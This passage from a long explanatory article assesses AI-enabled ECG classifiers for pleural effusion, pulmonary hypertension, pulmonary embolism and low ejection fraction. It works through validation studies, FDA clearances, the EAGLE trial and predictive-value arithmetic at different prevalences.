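With the low threshold, the clinic would X-ray about two-thirds of everyone it screened, and roughly one alarm in 75 would be correct. The high threshold would cut the false alarms to 990 but miss two of every three effusions. No threshold keeps both misses and false alarms at a tolerable level, because the two curves overlap too much.

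Whether any of these rows is worth having depends on how many unnecessary X-rays one would accept to find one case. Decision curve analysis, which Matejas and colleagues used for their five best findings, turns this into a number called the net benefit:

net benefit = (true positives ÷ n) − (false positives ÷ n) × p ÷ (1 − p)

Here n is the number of people screened and p is the lowest risk at which a clinic would order an X-ray. Setting p at 5% means accepting 19 unnecessary X-rays for each useful one. At that rate all three rows have a negative net benefit, so the clinic would do better to screen nobody. The high threshold reaches zero net benefit only if the clinic accepts 30 unnecessary X-rays per case, and the low threshold only if it accepts 74. An X-ray is cheap and involves little radiation, so some clinics might accept 30, but those with too few X-rays are the least likely to.

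### Why this model can't run on a watch

Three of the nine measurements are electrical axes, and an axis needs at least two leads. In the usual simplified picture, the heart's activity at any moment is an arrow of length A, pointing at an angle θ in the vertical plane of the chest. Each lead records how much of the arrow lies along its own direction:

- lead I = A cos θ
- lead II = A cos (θ − 60°)

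With both leads, one can solve for A and θ, but a watch normally records only lead I, where many arrows produce the same value. For example, a normal axis of 45° looks identical in lead I to an axis of −45°, which is clearly abnormal and can indicate a conduction fault, because cos 45° = cos (−45°).

Boosted trees of this kind accept missing values, so a developer could enter the timing measurements from a watch, leave the axes blank and still get a score, possibly with no warning. Nobody has tested the model this way, so its accuracy would be unknown. The timings would also differ from those of a 12-lead machine, which can take the start of the QRS complex from whichever lead shows it first. In lead I alone, the first part of the complex may be flat, which makes the complex look shorter.

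A network that reads a single lead's waveform wouldn't need the axes. In Palanchuk's thesis, going from twelve leads to one lowered the AUROC for NT-proBNP only from 0.876 to 0.849. That is encouraging, but the thesis used lead II from a hospital machine, whereas a watch records lead I.

### A breathless patient at home

A person who uses such a test at home may be short of breath and wondering whether to see a doctor, in which case an effusion is far more likely than 1%. Suppose the chance is 20% and, optimistically, that the model works as well at home as it did in Boston. With the low threshold, an alarm would raise the chance of an effusion from 20% to about 25%, and a clear result would lower it to about 7%. With the high threshold, an alarm would raise it to about 45%, but a clear result would only lower it to about 16%.

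Someone who has become breathless needs a doctor's examination whatever the result, whether their chance of fluid around the lungs is one in six or one in four. The main danger is that they wait because of a negative result. Fluid in the lungs from heart failure can become life-threatening within hours, and the drugs that remove it work quickly once a doctor has recognised the problem. A negative result for effusion also does not rule out most other causes of breathlessness. These include pneumonia, which the model detects little better than chance, and blood clots in the lungs, which the next section covers.

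A false alarm for fluid would usually lead to an X-ray that shows none. It does more harm if someone treats the alarm as a diagnosis. For example, a relative might offer a spare diuretic, which increases urination, to a person who is breathless from pneumonia and already dehydrated. Even a correct alarm doesn't identify the cause of the fluid, and heart failure treatment won't help an effusion caused by an infection or a tumour.

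## Pulmonary hypertension and pulmonary embolism

Pulmonary hypertension and pulmonary embolism both affect the arteries that carry blood from the heart to the lungs. In pulmonary hypertension, the pressure in these arteries is too high, usually because of heart disease, lung disease or damage to the arteries. The condition tends to develop over years. In pulmonary embolism, a blood clot, often from a leg vein, travels to the lungs and suddenly blocks one or more of the arteries.

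Pulmonary hypertension and pulmonary embolism both cause breathlessness, but many other causes of breathlessness are more common. *Diagnostic performance of artificial intelligence–enabled electrocardiography for pulmonary hypertension* (Nazareth, Jamileh and colleagues, 2026) estimates that about 1% of people have pulmonary hypertension and cites delays of more than two years before diagnosis. Pulmonary embolism needs much faster diagnosis because a large clot can kill within hours.

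### Strain on the right side of the heart

An ECG can only detect pulmonary hypertension or a pulmonary embolism through its effect on the right ventricle, which pumps blood into the lungs. It can't show a clot or measure the pressure in an artery. The right ventricle has a thin wall because it normally works against low pressure. When the pressure rises slowly, the wall thickens and the chamber enlarges, but when a large clot blocks blood flow to the lungs, the chamber stretches within minutes.

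*A Comprehensive Review of Artificial Intelligence (AI) Applications in Pulmonary Hypertension (PH)* lists ECG signs of the disease, including a tall, peaked P wave, an electrical axis shifted to the right, and delayed conduction to the right ventricle. It also warns that a normal ECG can't exclude the disease. The left ventricle has much more muscle and dominates the tracing, so the right ventricle must change considerably before the change is noticeable. According to another review, *Artificial Intelligence in Pulmonary Hypertension*, the ordinary ECG mostly detects the disease at a late stage. A small clot in a side branch of the pulmonary artery may not strain the heart, and the ECG then has no sign of it for a classifier to detect.

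### A classifier for pulmonary hypertension

*An electrocardiogram-based AI algorithm for early detection of pulmonary hypertension* (DuBrock, Wagner and colleagues, 2024) is one of the largest studies of the subject. Researchers from the Mayo Clinic and Anumana, a company that develops ECG software, trained a network on raw 12-lead ECGs. The Mayo data included 39,823 patients who probably had the disease and 219,404 who probably didn't, and the researchers used 40% of these patients for the final test. They also tested the network on 30,301 patients at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee.

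The best reference test is right heart catheterisation, in which a doctor threads a tube through a vein into the heart and measures the pressure directly. An average above 20 millimetres of mercury (mmHg) at rest counts as pulmonary hypertension. Most patients never have this test, so the team otherwise relied on ultrasound, which measures how fast blood leaks backwards through the valve between the right atrium and right ventricle. A standard formula converts that speed, v, in metres per second, into a pressure difference in mmHg:

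pressure difference = 4 × v²

Mayo Clinic's *An electrocardiogram-based artificial intelligence algorithm for early detection of pulmonary hypertension* (2024) counts a speed above 3.4 m/s as disease and a speed of 2.8 m/s or less as its absence. These limits correspond to peak pressures of about 46 and 31 mmHg, which aren't comparable with the catheter limit of 20 mmHg because that is an average pressure. Patients between the two speed limits were excluded unless they had a catheter measurement. This makes the labels cleaner but removes many borderline cases, which risks the spectrum bias described in the first section. Nazareth and colleagues report that 66% of the Mayo cases had only the ultrasound label.

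The team also tested the network on older ECGs from people who were later diagnosed with pulmonary hypertension. Healio's *Electrocardiogram-based AI algorithm identifies pulmonary hypertension before diagnosis* (2024) gives the AUROC for each period before diagnosis.

| When the patient had the ECG | Mayo Clinic | Vanderbilt |
|---|---|---|
| Within a month of diagnosis | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| 6 to 18 months before | 0.86 | 0.81 |
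| 18 to 36 months before | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| 36 to 60 months before | 0.79 | 0.73 |

Around the time of diagnosis, sensitivity was 85.5% and specificity was 83.8% at Mayo, compared with 82.3% and 77.0% at Vanderbilt. Performance was lower in the earlier periods, as would be expected if the right ventricle was under less strain then.

### The 2026 validations

In March 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration cleared Anumana's classifier, trained on the same Mayo patients, for adults with breathlessness. According to the FDA (2026), the company validated it on 21,066 existing patient records from five US health systems. Sensitivity was 73.0% and specificity 74.4%, both lower than at Mayo or Vanderbilt. A different threshold can't fully explain this, because moving the threshold raises one figure and lowers the other.

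Part of the difference probably comes from the mix of patients. Four-fifths of the cases in the new study had a catheter measurement, which can identify mild disease, whereas the ultrasound cutoff selects people with high pressures. The classifier found 71.1% of the catheter cases and 80.8% of the ultrasound ones. The patient mix doesn't fully explain the difference, however, because Nazareth and colleagues report that DuBrock's results hardly changed when the team counted only catheter-confirmed cases. Sensitivity also varied with body weight, from 76.7% in people with a body mass index under 30 to 64.2% in those at 35 or above, who are often breathless for other reasons and so could easily go undiagnosed.

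Nearly half of the records in the validation came from people with pulmonary hypertension. To estimate the predictive values in ordinary use, the company assumed a prevalence of 4.36%, the figure among breathless Mayo patients who had an ECG. For 10,000 such people, the arithmetic is as follows:

- 436 have the disease. The classifier flags 73.0% of them, or 318, and misses 118.
- 9,564 don't have it. The classifier clears 74.4% of them, or 7,116, and flags 2,448.
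- Positive predictive value = 318 ÷ (318 + 2,448) = 11.5%
- Negative predictive value = 7,116 ÷ (7,116 + 118) = 98.4%

About one alarm in nine is correct. A negative result lowers a person's chance of having the disease from 4.4% to 1.6%, a smaller change than readers might expect from a negative predictive value of 98.4%. In the general public, at a prevalence of 1%, only one alarm in 36 would be correct, even if sensitivity and specificity stayed the same.

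A competing product from Tempus followed in August 2026. Its summary, also published by the FDA, reports a sensitivity of 87.9% and a specificity of 71.5% on 1,016 ECGs from three US sites. However, the sensitivity figure includes catheter-measured cases only from 25 mmHg upwards, although the product is meant to detect pressures above 20 mmHg. With the 20 mmHg limit, sensitivity is 82.7%. Subtracting one set of counts from the other leaves 129 patients with mildly raised pressure, of whom the classifier flagged 74 (57%). The group is small, but the result fits the expectation that early disease is harder to detect on an ECG.

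In their product instructions, Anumana advises doctors not to let a negative result stop further tests in a high-risk patient, and Tempus states that results "do not rule-out pulmonary hypertension". Both products need a resting 12-lead ECG. Anumana's excludes recordings with fewer leads and those from patients who are moving about, so it isn't suitable for use with a watch.

Better accuracy may require more than an ECG. The CorVista System, which uses its own set of electrodes and a pulse sensor, had a sensitivity of 82% and a specificity of 92% in a study by McLean, Rommel, Steuter and colleagues. At the same 4.36% prevalence, about one in three of its alarms would be correct.

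All of this evidence on ECG classifiers comes from past records. Nazareth and colleagues searched the literature up to July 2026 and found seven studies, none of them prospective. The pooled AUROC was 0.885, but the studies defined the disease so differently that this average is hard to interpret.

Randomised trials have started. *MOMENTOUS* (Kulkarni, Flaherty and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial of the Tempus classifier in people with interstitial lung disease, a group of conditions that scar the lungs and can lead to pulmonary hypertension. In one group, patients with a high-risk ECG get an ultrasound scan and a catheter test, paid for by the study. The other group gets usual care, and its doctors don't see the AI result. The main outcome is the number of new diagnoses among high-risk patients after six months. DecenTrialz's *Multi-site Study of the Clinical Impact of an AI-assisted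 Approach to Referring* listed the trial as still recruiting in May 2026, with a target of 900 participants.

The trial could easily find more disease in the AI group because everyone at high risk in that group is offered the definitive test. It won't show whether the classifier chooses patients better than a lung specialist who could order the same number of tests. Patients with a low-risk ECG don't get the study's tests, so the trial will also provide little information about missed cases. A larger Taiwanese trial of a different classifier aims to enrol 8,666 participants, according to Syfrah (2025), a website that reproduces trial registrations. That trial counts only pressures above 50 mmHg on ultrasound, so it targets advanced disease.

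### Blood clots in the lungs

The Mayo Clinic also produced the main study of pulmonary embolism. *Electrocardiogram Signal Analysis With a Machine Learning Model* (Wysokinski, Meverden and colleagues, 2024) covered 79,894 patients who had an ECG within six hours of a CT scan of the lung arteries. The team used software to identify new clots from the radiologists' reports, and it found them in 9.3% of the patients. When the team checked the software's results by hand, they were right more than 99% of the time, so label errors matter less here than in the X-ray studies of the previous section.

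The network detected pulmonary embolism of any severity with an AUROC of 0.69, a sensitivity of 63.5% and a specificity of 64.7%. It did better on severe cases, defined as a clot straddling the point where the main lung artery divides or visibly straining the right ventricle, with an AUROC of 0.84 and a sensitivity of 80.8%. These figures imply a sensitivity of only about 60% for milder cases.

The network's errors also differed by sex. Among patients under 50, it found 69.5% of the embolisms in men but only 41.1% in women. It also raised fewer false alarms in young women, which suggests that it generally gave them lower scores and that a single threshold for all patients worked poorly for them. The team had started from a network trained to recognise a patient's sex from the ECG, which may have contributed. Wysokinski and colleagues point instead to the small number of young women with clots.

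*What Else Can AI See in a Digital ECG?* describes a Portuguese model that raised no false alarms in a test on 103 ECGs but found only half of the embolisms. An alarm from such a model might help a patient get a scan sooner, but a negative result would do little to rule out an embolism.

### Why a negative result is dangerous

Wysokinski and colleagues emphasise the model's negative predictive values of 94.5% for any embolism and 99.5% for a severe one. *Artificial Intelligence-Driven Integration of ECG and Molecular Biomarkers in Pulmonary Embolism*, a 2026 review, concludes from them that the model has the potential to "rapidly and reliably rule out PE". The figures don't support this. Calling every patient clear would have been right 90.7% of the time for any embolism and 98.5% for a severe one. One in 18 patients the model cleared had a clot, and it missed about 44 of the 228 severe cases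 in the test group. Wysokinski and colleagues acknowledge that the rarity of severe cases partly explains the 99.5%.

Doctors currently begin ruling out an embolism with a score, such as the Wells score, that uses the patient's symptoms and history to estimate how likely a clot is. If a clot seems unlikely, they order a blood test for D-dimer, a fragment that the body releases as it breaks down clots. A negative test usually means the patient doesn't need a scan.

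The Mayo data allow a rough comparison between the ECG network and the D-dimer blood test. Among patients who had the blood test, it was positive in 96.7% of those with an embolism and 85.0% of those without. In 1,000 patients like these, 93 would have an embolism. The ECG network would miss 34 of them and D-dimer about 3, but the network would correctly clear 587 people without a clot and D-dimer only 136. Everyone in the study had a CT scan, which people with a negative D-dimer usually don't get. The data therefore leave out many people whom the blood test correctly cleared and possibly a few whom it missed, so they understate how often it clears people without a clot and may overstate how often it detects one. Even so, this is unlikely to explain such a large difference in missed clots. Doctors accept D-dimer's many false alarms because an untreated clot can be followed by a larger one.

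A negative ECG result is least reliable in the patients for whom doctors would most want to use it. Wysokinski and colleagues suggest that the test could help when a patient is too unstable to wait for a scan and the doctor must decide whether to give blood thinners immediately. If 30% of such patients had a severe embolism, then at the published sensitivity and specificity, 11% of those with a negative result would still have one. A false positive is also dangerous, because a tear in the aorta can cause similar symptoms and raise D-dimer, and blood thinners can make the bleeding fatal. A better bedside test would be very useful, but this one is too inaccurate to decide treatment.

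### Lung disease or general illness?

As with the X-ray findings, a classifier might score well on these diseases by detecting old age or general illness. Left-sided heart disease complicates this further because it is a common cause of pulmonary hypertension and independently changes the ECG.

The emergency-care study by Strodthoff and colleagues, cited in the previous section for its results on age, gives good reason to worry. Their single network predicted 1,079 diagnosis codes and reached an AUROC above 0.8 for 439 of them. For 253 codes, the lower end of the confidence interval was also above 0.8, and 172 of those were not heart conditions.

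One network predicted a code for pulmonary heart disease, the category that includes pulmonary hypertension, with an AUROC of 0.943. That score alone does not show that the network detects signs specific to lung disease, because it also scored 0.894 for alcohol dependence with intoxication, 0.875 for pressure ulcers of the back and 0.864 for post-traumatic stress disorder. A pressure ulcer is unlikely to affect an ECG directly, but people who get one are often frail, thin and seriously ill, which does affect the recording. The network scored 0.944 for very low body weight, so it may well have relied on signs of thinness to predict pressure ulcers.

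An ECG network can score fairly well using only crude features of the recording. Lewis, Chiu and colleagues (2026), in *MS-ECG-FM*, compared networks on a set of structural heart diseases. A network with random, untrained filters and only a simple final step fitted to the labels had an AUROC of 0.761, compared with 0.834 for the best trained network. An AUROC in the 0.70s is therefore weak evidence that a network has learned a subtle sign of disease.

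There is also evidence that the lung classifiers detect something more specific. DuBrock's patients with pulmonary hypertension were on average 8.5 years older than the controls at Mayo and 5.9 years older at Vanderbilt. If ages in each group had a standard deviation of about 15 years, age alone would give AUROCs of about 0.66 and 0.61, far below the 0.92 and 0.88 at diagnosis. The AUROCs were similar when the analysis included only breathless patients, so the network wasn't just separating people with symptoms from people without. In the embolism study, the controls were ill enough for a doctor to have ordered a CT scan, and the network still did better as the strain on the heart increased. This pattern would be expected if the network detected right-heart strain, but patients with large clots are also sicker in general and tend to have faster heartbeats, which could contribute to it.

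In Anumana's validation, by contrast, false alarms were more common among people cleared by a catheter test (33%) than among those cleared by ultrasound (24%). Doctors order a catheter test only when they have a reason, so the catheter group probably had more heart and lung disease, and the classifier seems to have flagged some of it as pulmonary hypertension. The Tempus study can't test this explanation, because the controls it selected by ultrasound had to have a normally functioning left ventricle, which excluded many of the patients most likely to trigger false alarms.

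The results from years before diagnosis are the hardest to interpret. Nazareth and colleagues note that the early ECGs may reflect patients' other existing diseases, or how often they used health care, rather than a treatable early stage of pulmonary hypertension. At Vanderbilt, the AUROC for the earliest ECGs was 0.73, not far above what age and existing heart disease might achieve. Comparing these patients with others of the same age would not show which explanation is right unless both groups had the same heart and lung diseases.

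An alarm that is not fully specific to pulmonary hypertension can still be useful, because the next step is an ultrasound scan, which would also reveal a weak left ventricle or a diseased valve. A false alarm for pulmonary embolism is more dangerous, because a doctor may have to start treatment before a scan can show that the alarm was wrong.

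## Weak heart pumping: from validation study to primary care

The left ventricle, the heart's main pumping chamber, never empties completely. Its ejection fraction is the share of its blood that it expels with each beat:

ejection fraction = (volume when full − volume after the beat) ÷ volume when full

A healthy ejection fraction is typically about 60%, and doctors often count 40% or less as low. Barboza and colleagues found that weak pumping was the only condition in their review for which several independent tests had compared similar classifiers against the same kind of scan. Researchers have also run randomised trials to see whether these classifiers change what doctors find.

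### Why weak pumping became the main target

Many people with a low ejection fraction feel well. In their 2026 review, Kim and colleagues estimate that 1.4% to 4% of the population have weak pumping without symptoms. Rhee, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence–Driven Electrocardiogram Screening for Asymptomatic Left Ventricular Systolic Dysfunction*, cite research that linked this condition to more than eight times the risk of heart failure with symptoms and twice the risk of death.

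Drugs can slow the decline and prolong life, especially if treatment starts early. Weak pumping is easier to screen for than pulmonary hypertension because an ultrasound scan can confirm it without a needle or a catheter. But scanning everyone would cost too much, and Kim and colleagues call the results of screening with the NT-proBNP blood test disappointing. The ECG may work better than the blood test. *Artificial intelligence–enabled electrocardiography for assessment of left ventricular systolic dysfunction* (Bollmann, Pradler and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of 1,606 breathless emergency patients in which an ECG classifier had an AUROC of 0.89 and the blood test 0.80.

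Doctors can't diagnose weak pumping from an ECG by eye. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence-enabled electrocardiography from scientific research to clinical application*, explain that the familiar signs, such as tall QRS complexes from uncontrolled high blood pressure, point to its causes but don't establish that the heart pumps weakly. A network can combine many fainter signs. Bollmann and colleagues describe a Japanese group that extracted six recognisable signs from its network, including low voltage and a delay in activating the ventricle. Cardiologists who studied these signs improved their accuracy at spotting weak pumping from 62.9% to 73.9%, which is some evidence that the network relied at least partly on real features of the heart's electrical activity.

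### From a research model to a product

In *Screening for cardiac contractile dysfunction using an artificial intelligence–enabled electrocardiogram*, Attia, Kapa and colleagues (2019) used ECGs and scans from 44,959 Mayo Clinic patients to build a network that detects an ejection fraction of 35% or less. In another 52,870 patients, the network had an AUROC of 0.93, a sensitivity of 86.3% and a specificity of 85.7%.

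The network cuts each ten-second recording into overlapping two-second pieces. Its first six layers detect patterns in each lead separately, and another layer then combines the leads. The team set the threshold at a score of 0.256.

Anumana, the company behind the pulmonary hypertension classifier in the previous section, turned the network into a product. *Multisite, External Validation of an AI-Enabled ECG Algorithm* (Carter, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) reports that the developers rebuilt the network in different software and changed the target to an ejection fraction of 40% or less, the limit in heart failure guidelines. They also added filters and a check that rejects unsuitable recordings. The FDA cleared the product in 2023.

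Under US rules, the product reports only "positive" or "negative", so a doctor can't distinguish a patient who barely crossed the threshold from one with a very high score, who is much more likely to have weak pumping. The clearance covers 12-lead ECGs, and versions for watches and stethoscopes need the separate tests described in later sections.

### The four-site validation

Carter and colleagues published the main test of the finished product in January 2026, more than two years after the FDA had used its results. They collected 16,000 records, one per patient, from four institutions outside the Mayo Clinic:

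- Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston
- Montefiore Medical Center in New York
- Monument Health in Rapid City, South Dakota
- the University of Utah in Salt Lake City

Every patient had an ECG and an ultrasound scan within 30 days of each other, with a median gap of about a day. The researchers accepted only ejection fractions that the hospital had calculated from the outline of the ventricle in two views, not estimates by eye, which are less reliable. No central laboratory remeasured the scans. The researchers also excluded patients whose ECGs showed a pacemaker's rhythm, because the original training data included no such ECGs.

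The product rejected 2,040 of the 16,000 ECGs, or about one in eight. It rejected 1,719 of these because of a filter setting on the machine that had recorded the ECG. Of the remaining 13,960 patients, 1,096 (7.9%) had a low ejection fraction.

Before the analysis, the team decided that the product would pass only if the lower end of the 95% confidence interval was above 80% for both sensitivity and specificity. The product met both criteria.

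| | Result | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 84.5% | 82.2% to 86.6% |
| Specificity | 83.6% | 82.9% to 84.2% |
| Positive predictive value | 30.5% | 28.8% to 32.1% |
| Negative predictive value | 98.4% | 98.2% to 98.7% |

Meeting the pass mark shows that the product performed about as well as its developers had predicted, but not that it is accurate enough for a particular use. At 1% prevalence, only about one in 26 alarms from a classifier with 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity would be correct.

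Carter and colleagues also ran a worst-case analysis that counted every rejected ECG as an error. Sensitivity fell to 76.5% and specificity to 72.7%, both below the target. This analysis is harsh, since a clinic could reduce rejections by changing the filter setting on its machines, but a clinic that didn't know about the setting might have many of its ECGs rejected.

The classifier was best at finding severe cases. It flagged 92% of patients with an ejection fraction of 30% or less, about 77% of those between 30% and 40%, about 51% of those between 40% and 50%, and 14% of those at 50% or above. The study counted patients between 40% and 50% as healthy. The 77% and 51% figures come from subtracting the published counts from one another.

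Anumana paid for the study, and several of its employees are among the authors. The Mayo Clinic, which could earn money from the product, ran the analysis and had sole access to the data. The patients were not in the classifier's development data, so this was an external validation, but researchers with no stake in the result have done far less testing. *Artificial Intelligence-Enhanced Electrocardiogram Models for Detection of Left Ventricular Dysfunction* (2026) describes an independent comparison of several such classifiers on 1,203 patients, with AUROCs from 0.83 to 0.93. According to Bollmann and colleagues, the researchers identified 51 published models but could obtain only four for testing.

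### The same classifier at lower prevalence

Everyone in the four-site study had undergone a heart scan, usually because a doctor saw a reason for one, and 24% had a history of heart failure. Among people who feel well, a 1% or 2% prevalence of weak heart pumping is more realistic. The table applies the study's sensitivity and specificity to 10,000 people at each prevalence.

| | 7.9% (as in the study) | 2% | 1% |
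|---|---|---|---|
| People with a low ejection fraction | 785 | 200 | 100 |
| Cases found | 663 | 169 | 85 |
| Cases missed | 122 | 31 | 15 |
| False alarms | 1,511 | 1,607 | 1,624 |
| Positive predictive value | 30.5% | 9.5% | 4.9% |
| Negative predictive value | 98.4% | 99.6% | 99.8% |

At 2% prevalence, about one alarm in 11 is correct, and at 1%, about one in 20. The number of false alarms hardly changes, because nearly everyone is healthy in all three groups.

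The negative predictive value rises from left to right because weak pumping becomes rarer, but the classifier misses the same 15.5% of cases in every column. If a national programme tested a million people at 1% prevalence, 99.8% of negative results would be correct, but 1,550 of the 10,000 people with weak pumping would be told their result was negative.

Carter and colleagues suggest using a negative result to postpone a scan when nothing else points to heart disease. A negative result usefully lowers a 2% risk to about 0.4%, but a doctor would seldom order a scan for someone at 2% risk anyway. In a breathless patient with a 30% risk, a negative result would leave a risk of about 7%, which is too high to stop investigating. According to Bollmann and colleagues' summary, the product's instructions warn that a negative result doesn't rule out a low ejection fraction, particularly in higher-risk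 patients.

The table also assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay the same in healthier people, which is unlikely. In the four-site study, the classifier had higher sensitivity and lower specificity in patients with a history of heart failure or a heart attack. In a group without such patients, it would probably raise fewer false alarms and miss more cases. The later section on structural heart disease covers differences between groups in more detail.

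The effect was large in the Russian test described in the first section, where the original classifier missed nearly three of every four cases at the Mayo threshold. When Attia, Tseng and colleagues (2021) lowered the threshold to 0.0163 in *External validation of a deep learning electrocardiogram algorithm to detect ventricular dysfunction*, the classifier found 22 of the 26 cases. But it flagged 1,543 people, or 36% of everyone tested, and only 1.4% of them had weak heart pumping.

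A Korean product did much better in healthy people. Rhee and colleagues tested it on 60,711 pairs of ECGs and scans from people who had paid for a health check in Seoul. Only 32 showed an ejection fraction of 40% or less, a prevalence of about one in 1,900. The product flagged 377 ECGs, including 29 of the 32 cases, so its positive predictive value was 7.7%. Anumana's figures from the four-site study would give a positive predictive value of less than 0.3% at that prevalence. With so few cases, the Korean product's true sensitivity could be as low as 79%. Rhee and colleagues estimate that finding one case would take 1,841 ECGs and 13 scans, though dividing the 60,711 ECGs by the 29 cases found gives about 2,090.

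Prevalence alone doesn't determine how well a classifier will work. *Validating ECG-Based Artificial Intelligence Models for Cardiomyopathy Detection in Obstetric Patients* (2026) tested two classifiers on 1,763 patients, of whom 7.3% had a low ejection fraction, almost the same share as in the four-site study. The sensitivities were only 46% and 64%, despite AUROCs of 0.87 and 0.93. To estimate how many cases a classifier will miss, a clinic needs results from patients like its own.

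### The EAGLE trial

EAGLE was the first large randomised trial of the Mayo classifier. It ran from August 2019 to March 2020, before the product existed, and Yao, Rushlow and colleagues (2021) reported the results in *Artificial intelligence-enabled electrocardiograms for identification of patients with low ejection fraction*. They randomly assigned 120 primary care teams from 45 clinics or hospitals, so that everyone in a team worked under the same conditions. The 181 clinicians in one group had access to the AI results, while the 177 in the other gave their usual care.

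The patients were 22,641 adults without known heart failure who had an ECG for any reason. The classifier read the ECGs in both groups, but only clinicians in the intervention group received the results. The main outcome was whether a patient was newly diagnosed with an ejection fraction of 50% or less within 90 days.

When a result was positive, the patient's clinician received an email advising them to consider an ultrasound scan. A report in the patient's electronic record briefly described the classifier and gave a telephone number for questions. Clinicians received reminders if they neither ordered a scan nor gave a reason for not ordering one. The reminders were weekly, according to *AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems in Primary Care*, a 2026 review. Negative results also appeared in the record but triggered no email.

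| | Usual care | With AI results |
|---|---|---|
| New diagnosis, all patients | 1.6% | 2.1% |
| New diagnosis, patients with a positive ECG | 14.5% | 19.5% |
| Ultrasound scan, all patients | 18.2% | 19.2% |
| Ultrasound scan, patients with a positive ECG | 38.1% | 49.6% |

The AI results led to about five extra diagnoses per 1,000 patients, with little increase in the total number of scans. The odds of a diagnosis were 1.32 times as high as under usual care, but the confidence interval ran from 1.01 to 1.61, so the true effect could be very small or quite large.

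Diagnoses rose by 5 percentage points among the 6% of patients the classifier flagged, which accounts for about 0.3 of the 0.5-point difference between the two groups. The other 0.2 points came from patients with negative results, whose clinicians got no alert, so chance or differences between the teams may explain part of the benefit. This split is approximate because the published percentages are rounded.

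The 50% limit also makes the result look more useful than it may have been. The classifier's original target was 35%, and doctors generally start the standard drugs for weak pumping at 40% or less. A patient at 48% counted as a new diagnosis in EAGLE, but might have received no new treatment.

### Why half of the alarms led to no scan

Clinicians who saw the AI results scanned 49.6% of the patients whose ECGs the AI had flagged. Clinicians providing usual care, who did not see the results, scanned 38.1% of flagged patients. Seeing the results therefore changed the decision for about one flagged patient in nine.

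The extra scans were worth doing. Assuming every diagnosis came from a scan, about 38% of scanned patients with a positive ECG had weak pumping under usual care, and 39% with the AI results. Some patients who had no scan probably had it too. *Artificial Intelligence‐Enabled Electrocardiogram Screening for Detection of Low Ejection Fraction* wrongly gives 19.5% as the share of scanned patients who had weak pumping, but that is the share of all patients with a positive ECG, whether or not they had a scan.

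Barry, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *Provider Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence–Guided Screening for Low Ejection Fraction*, interviewed 29 clinicians from ten of the trial's teams, five that had followed the advice most often and five that had followed it least. Both groups had similar complaints. Some alerts concerned patients with known heart disease, and one clinician began to disregard the alerts after a few of these. Other patients had more urgent problems, such as cancer or liver failure. Clinicians also didn't know whether to repeat a scan if the patient had already had one.

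Emailing the results made matters worse, because the emails came outside the electronic record and usually after the patient had left. Acting on one could mean an unplanned half-hour phone call. Some emails concerned ECGs that another department had ordered, and the clinicians weren't sure who was responsible. Several clinicians worried about the cost of a scan that turned out normal, which one of them put at several thousand dollars.

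A better-designed alert could solve some of these problems. But a clinician may be right to ignore an alert about a dying patient, and scanning every flagged patient would be a poor goal.

### What EAGLE did not measure

Yao and colleagues did not design their trial to test whether patients lived longer or stayed out of hospital. Ninety days is too short to show either, and the effect on deaths of a difference of five diagnoses per 1,000 people would be hard to detect. *Cost-Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Electrocardiograms for Early Detection of Low Ejection Fraction* uses a computer model to extend the trial's results over a lifetime, so the long-term benefits it reports are projections.

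EAGLE also provides little information about missed cases. The percentages imply that only about 17% of patients with a negative ECG had a scan, so nobody can calculate the classifier's true sensitivity from the trial.

*Artificial intelligence-assisted diagnosis and prognostication in low ejection fraction using electrocardiograms* (Tsai, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a later trial in Taiwan, had similar strengths and gaps. It included 13,631 hospital patients outside the heart wards. With AI alerts, doctors made new diagnoses at 1.5 times the usual rate. The number of scans didn't rise, but doctors chose better whom to scan and asked cardiologists for advice on 29.3% of the high-risk patients, compared with 23.5% under usual care. About half of the flagged patients again had no follow-up, and the trial did not show that the alerts saved lives.

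The pooled analysis of EAGLE, the Taiwanese trial and a smaller Nigerian one estimates that doctors must screen 204 people to find one extra case. It rates the certainty of the evidence on new diagnoses as high in the text but low in the table. The low rating is more convincing, because the trials used different limits and follow-up periods and the clinicians knew which group they were in. Two further randomised trials had not reported results by September 2026.

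### Are some false alarms early disease?

People whom the original Mayo classifier wrongly flagged had about four times the risk of later developing weak pumping (see the first section). König, Hohenstein and colleagues found almost the same ratio with a different classifier in German patients (*Artificial intelligence-based identification of left ventricular systolic dysfunction from 12-lead electrocardiograms*, 2023). Lin and colleagues call people with such a hidden risk "previvors".

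The idea is plausible because damage to the heart muscle could alter its electrical activity before the pumping weakens enough to show on a scan. The four-site study fits this, since the classifier flagged people with mildly reduced pumping much more often than those with normal pumping. About 470 of its 2,110 false alarms were in people with an ejection fraction between 40% and 50%. Whether these people count as healthy depends partly on the cutoff the researchers chose.

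Despite the fourfold risk, only 9% of the German patients with a normal scan and a high score developed weak pumping during follow-up. The classifier's AUROC for predicting it was 0.68, which rose to 0.75 when age, sex and the first ejection fraction were added. The ECG score still added information after the team adjusted for those three factors, so it wasn't simply a measure of age.

A more serious weakness in the follow-up data is that only 14.6% of the German patients had a second scan, and doctors tend to repeat a scan when a patient gets worse. The 9% is therefore probably too high for flagged people in general. The ratio of four could also be wrong in either direction, depending on who came back. The same caution applies to *Artificial Intelligence–Enabled ECG Screening for LVSD in LBBB* (2025), a study of people with left bundle branch block, a fault in the heart's electrical wiring.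 It found later weak pumping in 38% of those wrongly flagged, compared with 8.5% of those correctly cleared. These patients already had an abnormal ECG that would lead many doctors to watch them closely.

A positive ECG may also indicate poor health more generally. Alrumayh, Bächtiger and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence analysis of the single-lead ECG predicts long-term clinical outcomes*, followed London patients for two years after an ECG with the stethoscope version of the classifier. Among 832 people with a normal ejection fraction, 20.4% of those with a positive ECG died, compared with 9.6% of the others. After adjustment for age and other illnesses, a positive ECG was still associated with 1.59 times the risk of death. Hospital stays for heart failure were also more common after a positive ECG (6.3% against 0.9%), which supports the early-disease explanation. But the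 gap in deaths was twice as large in percentage points as the gap in hospital stays, so early weak pumping is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

### Overdiagnosis and the normal scan

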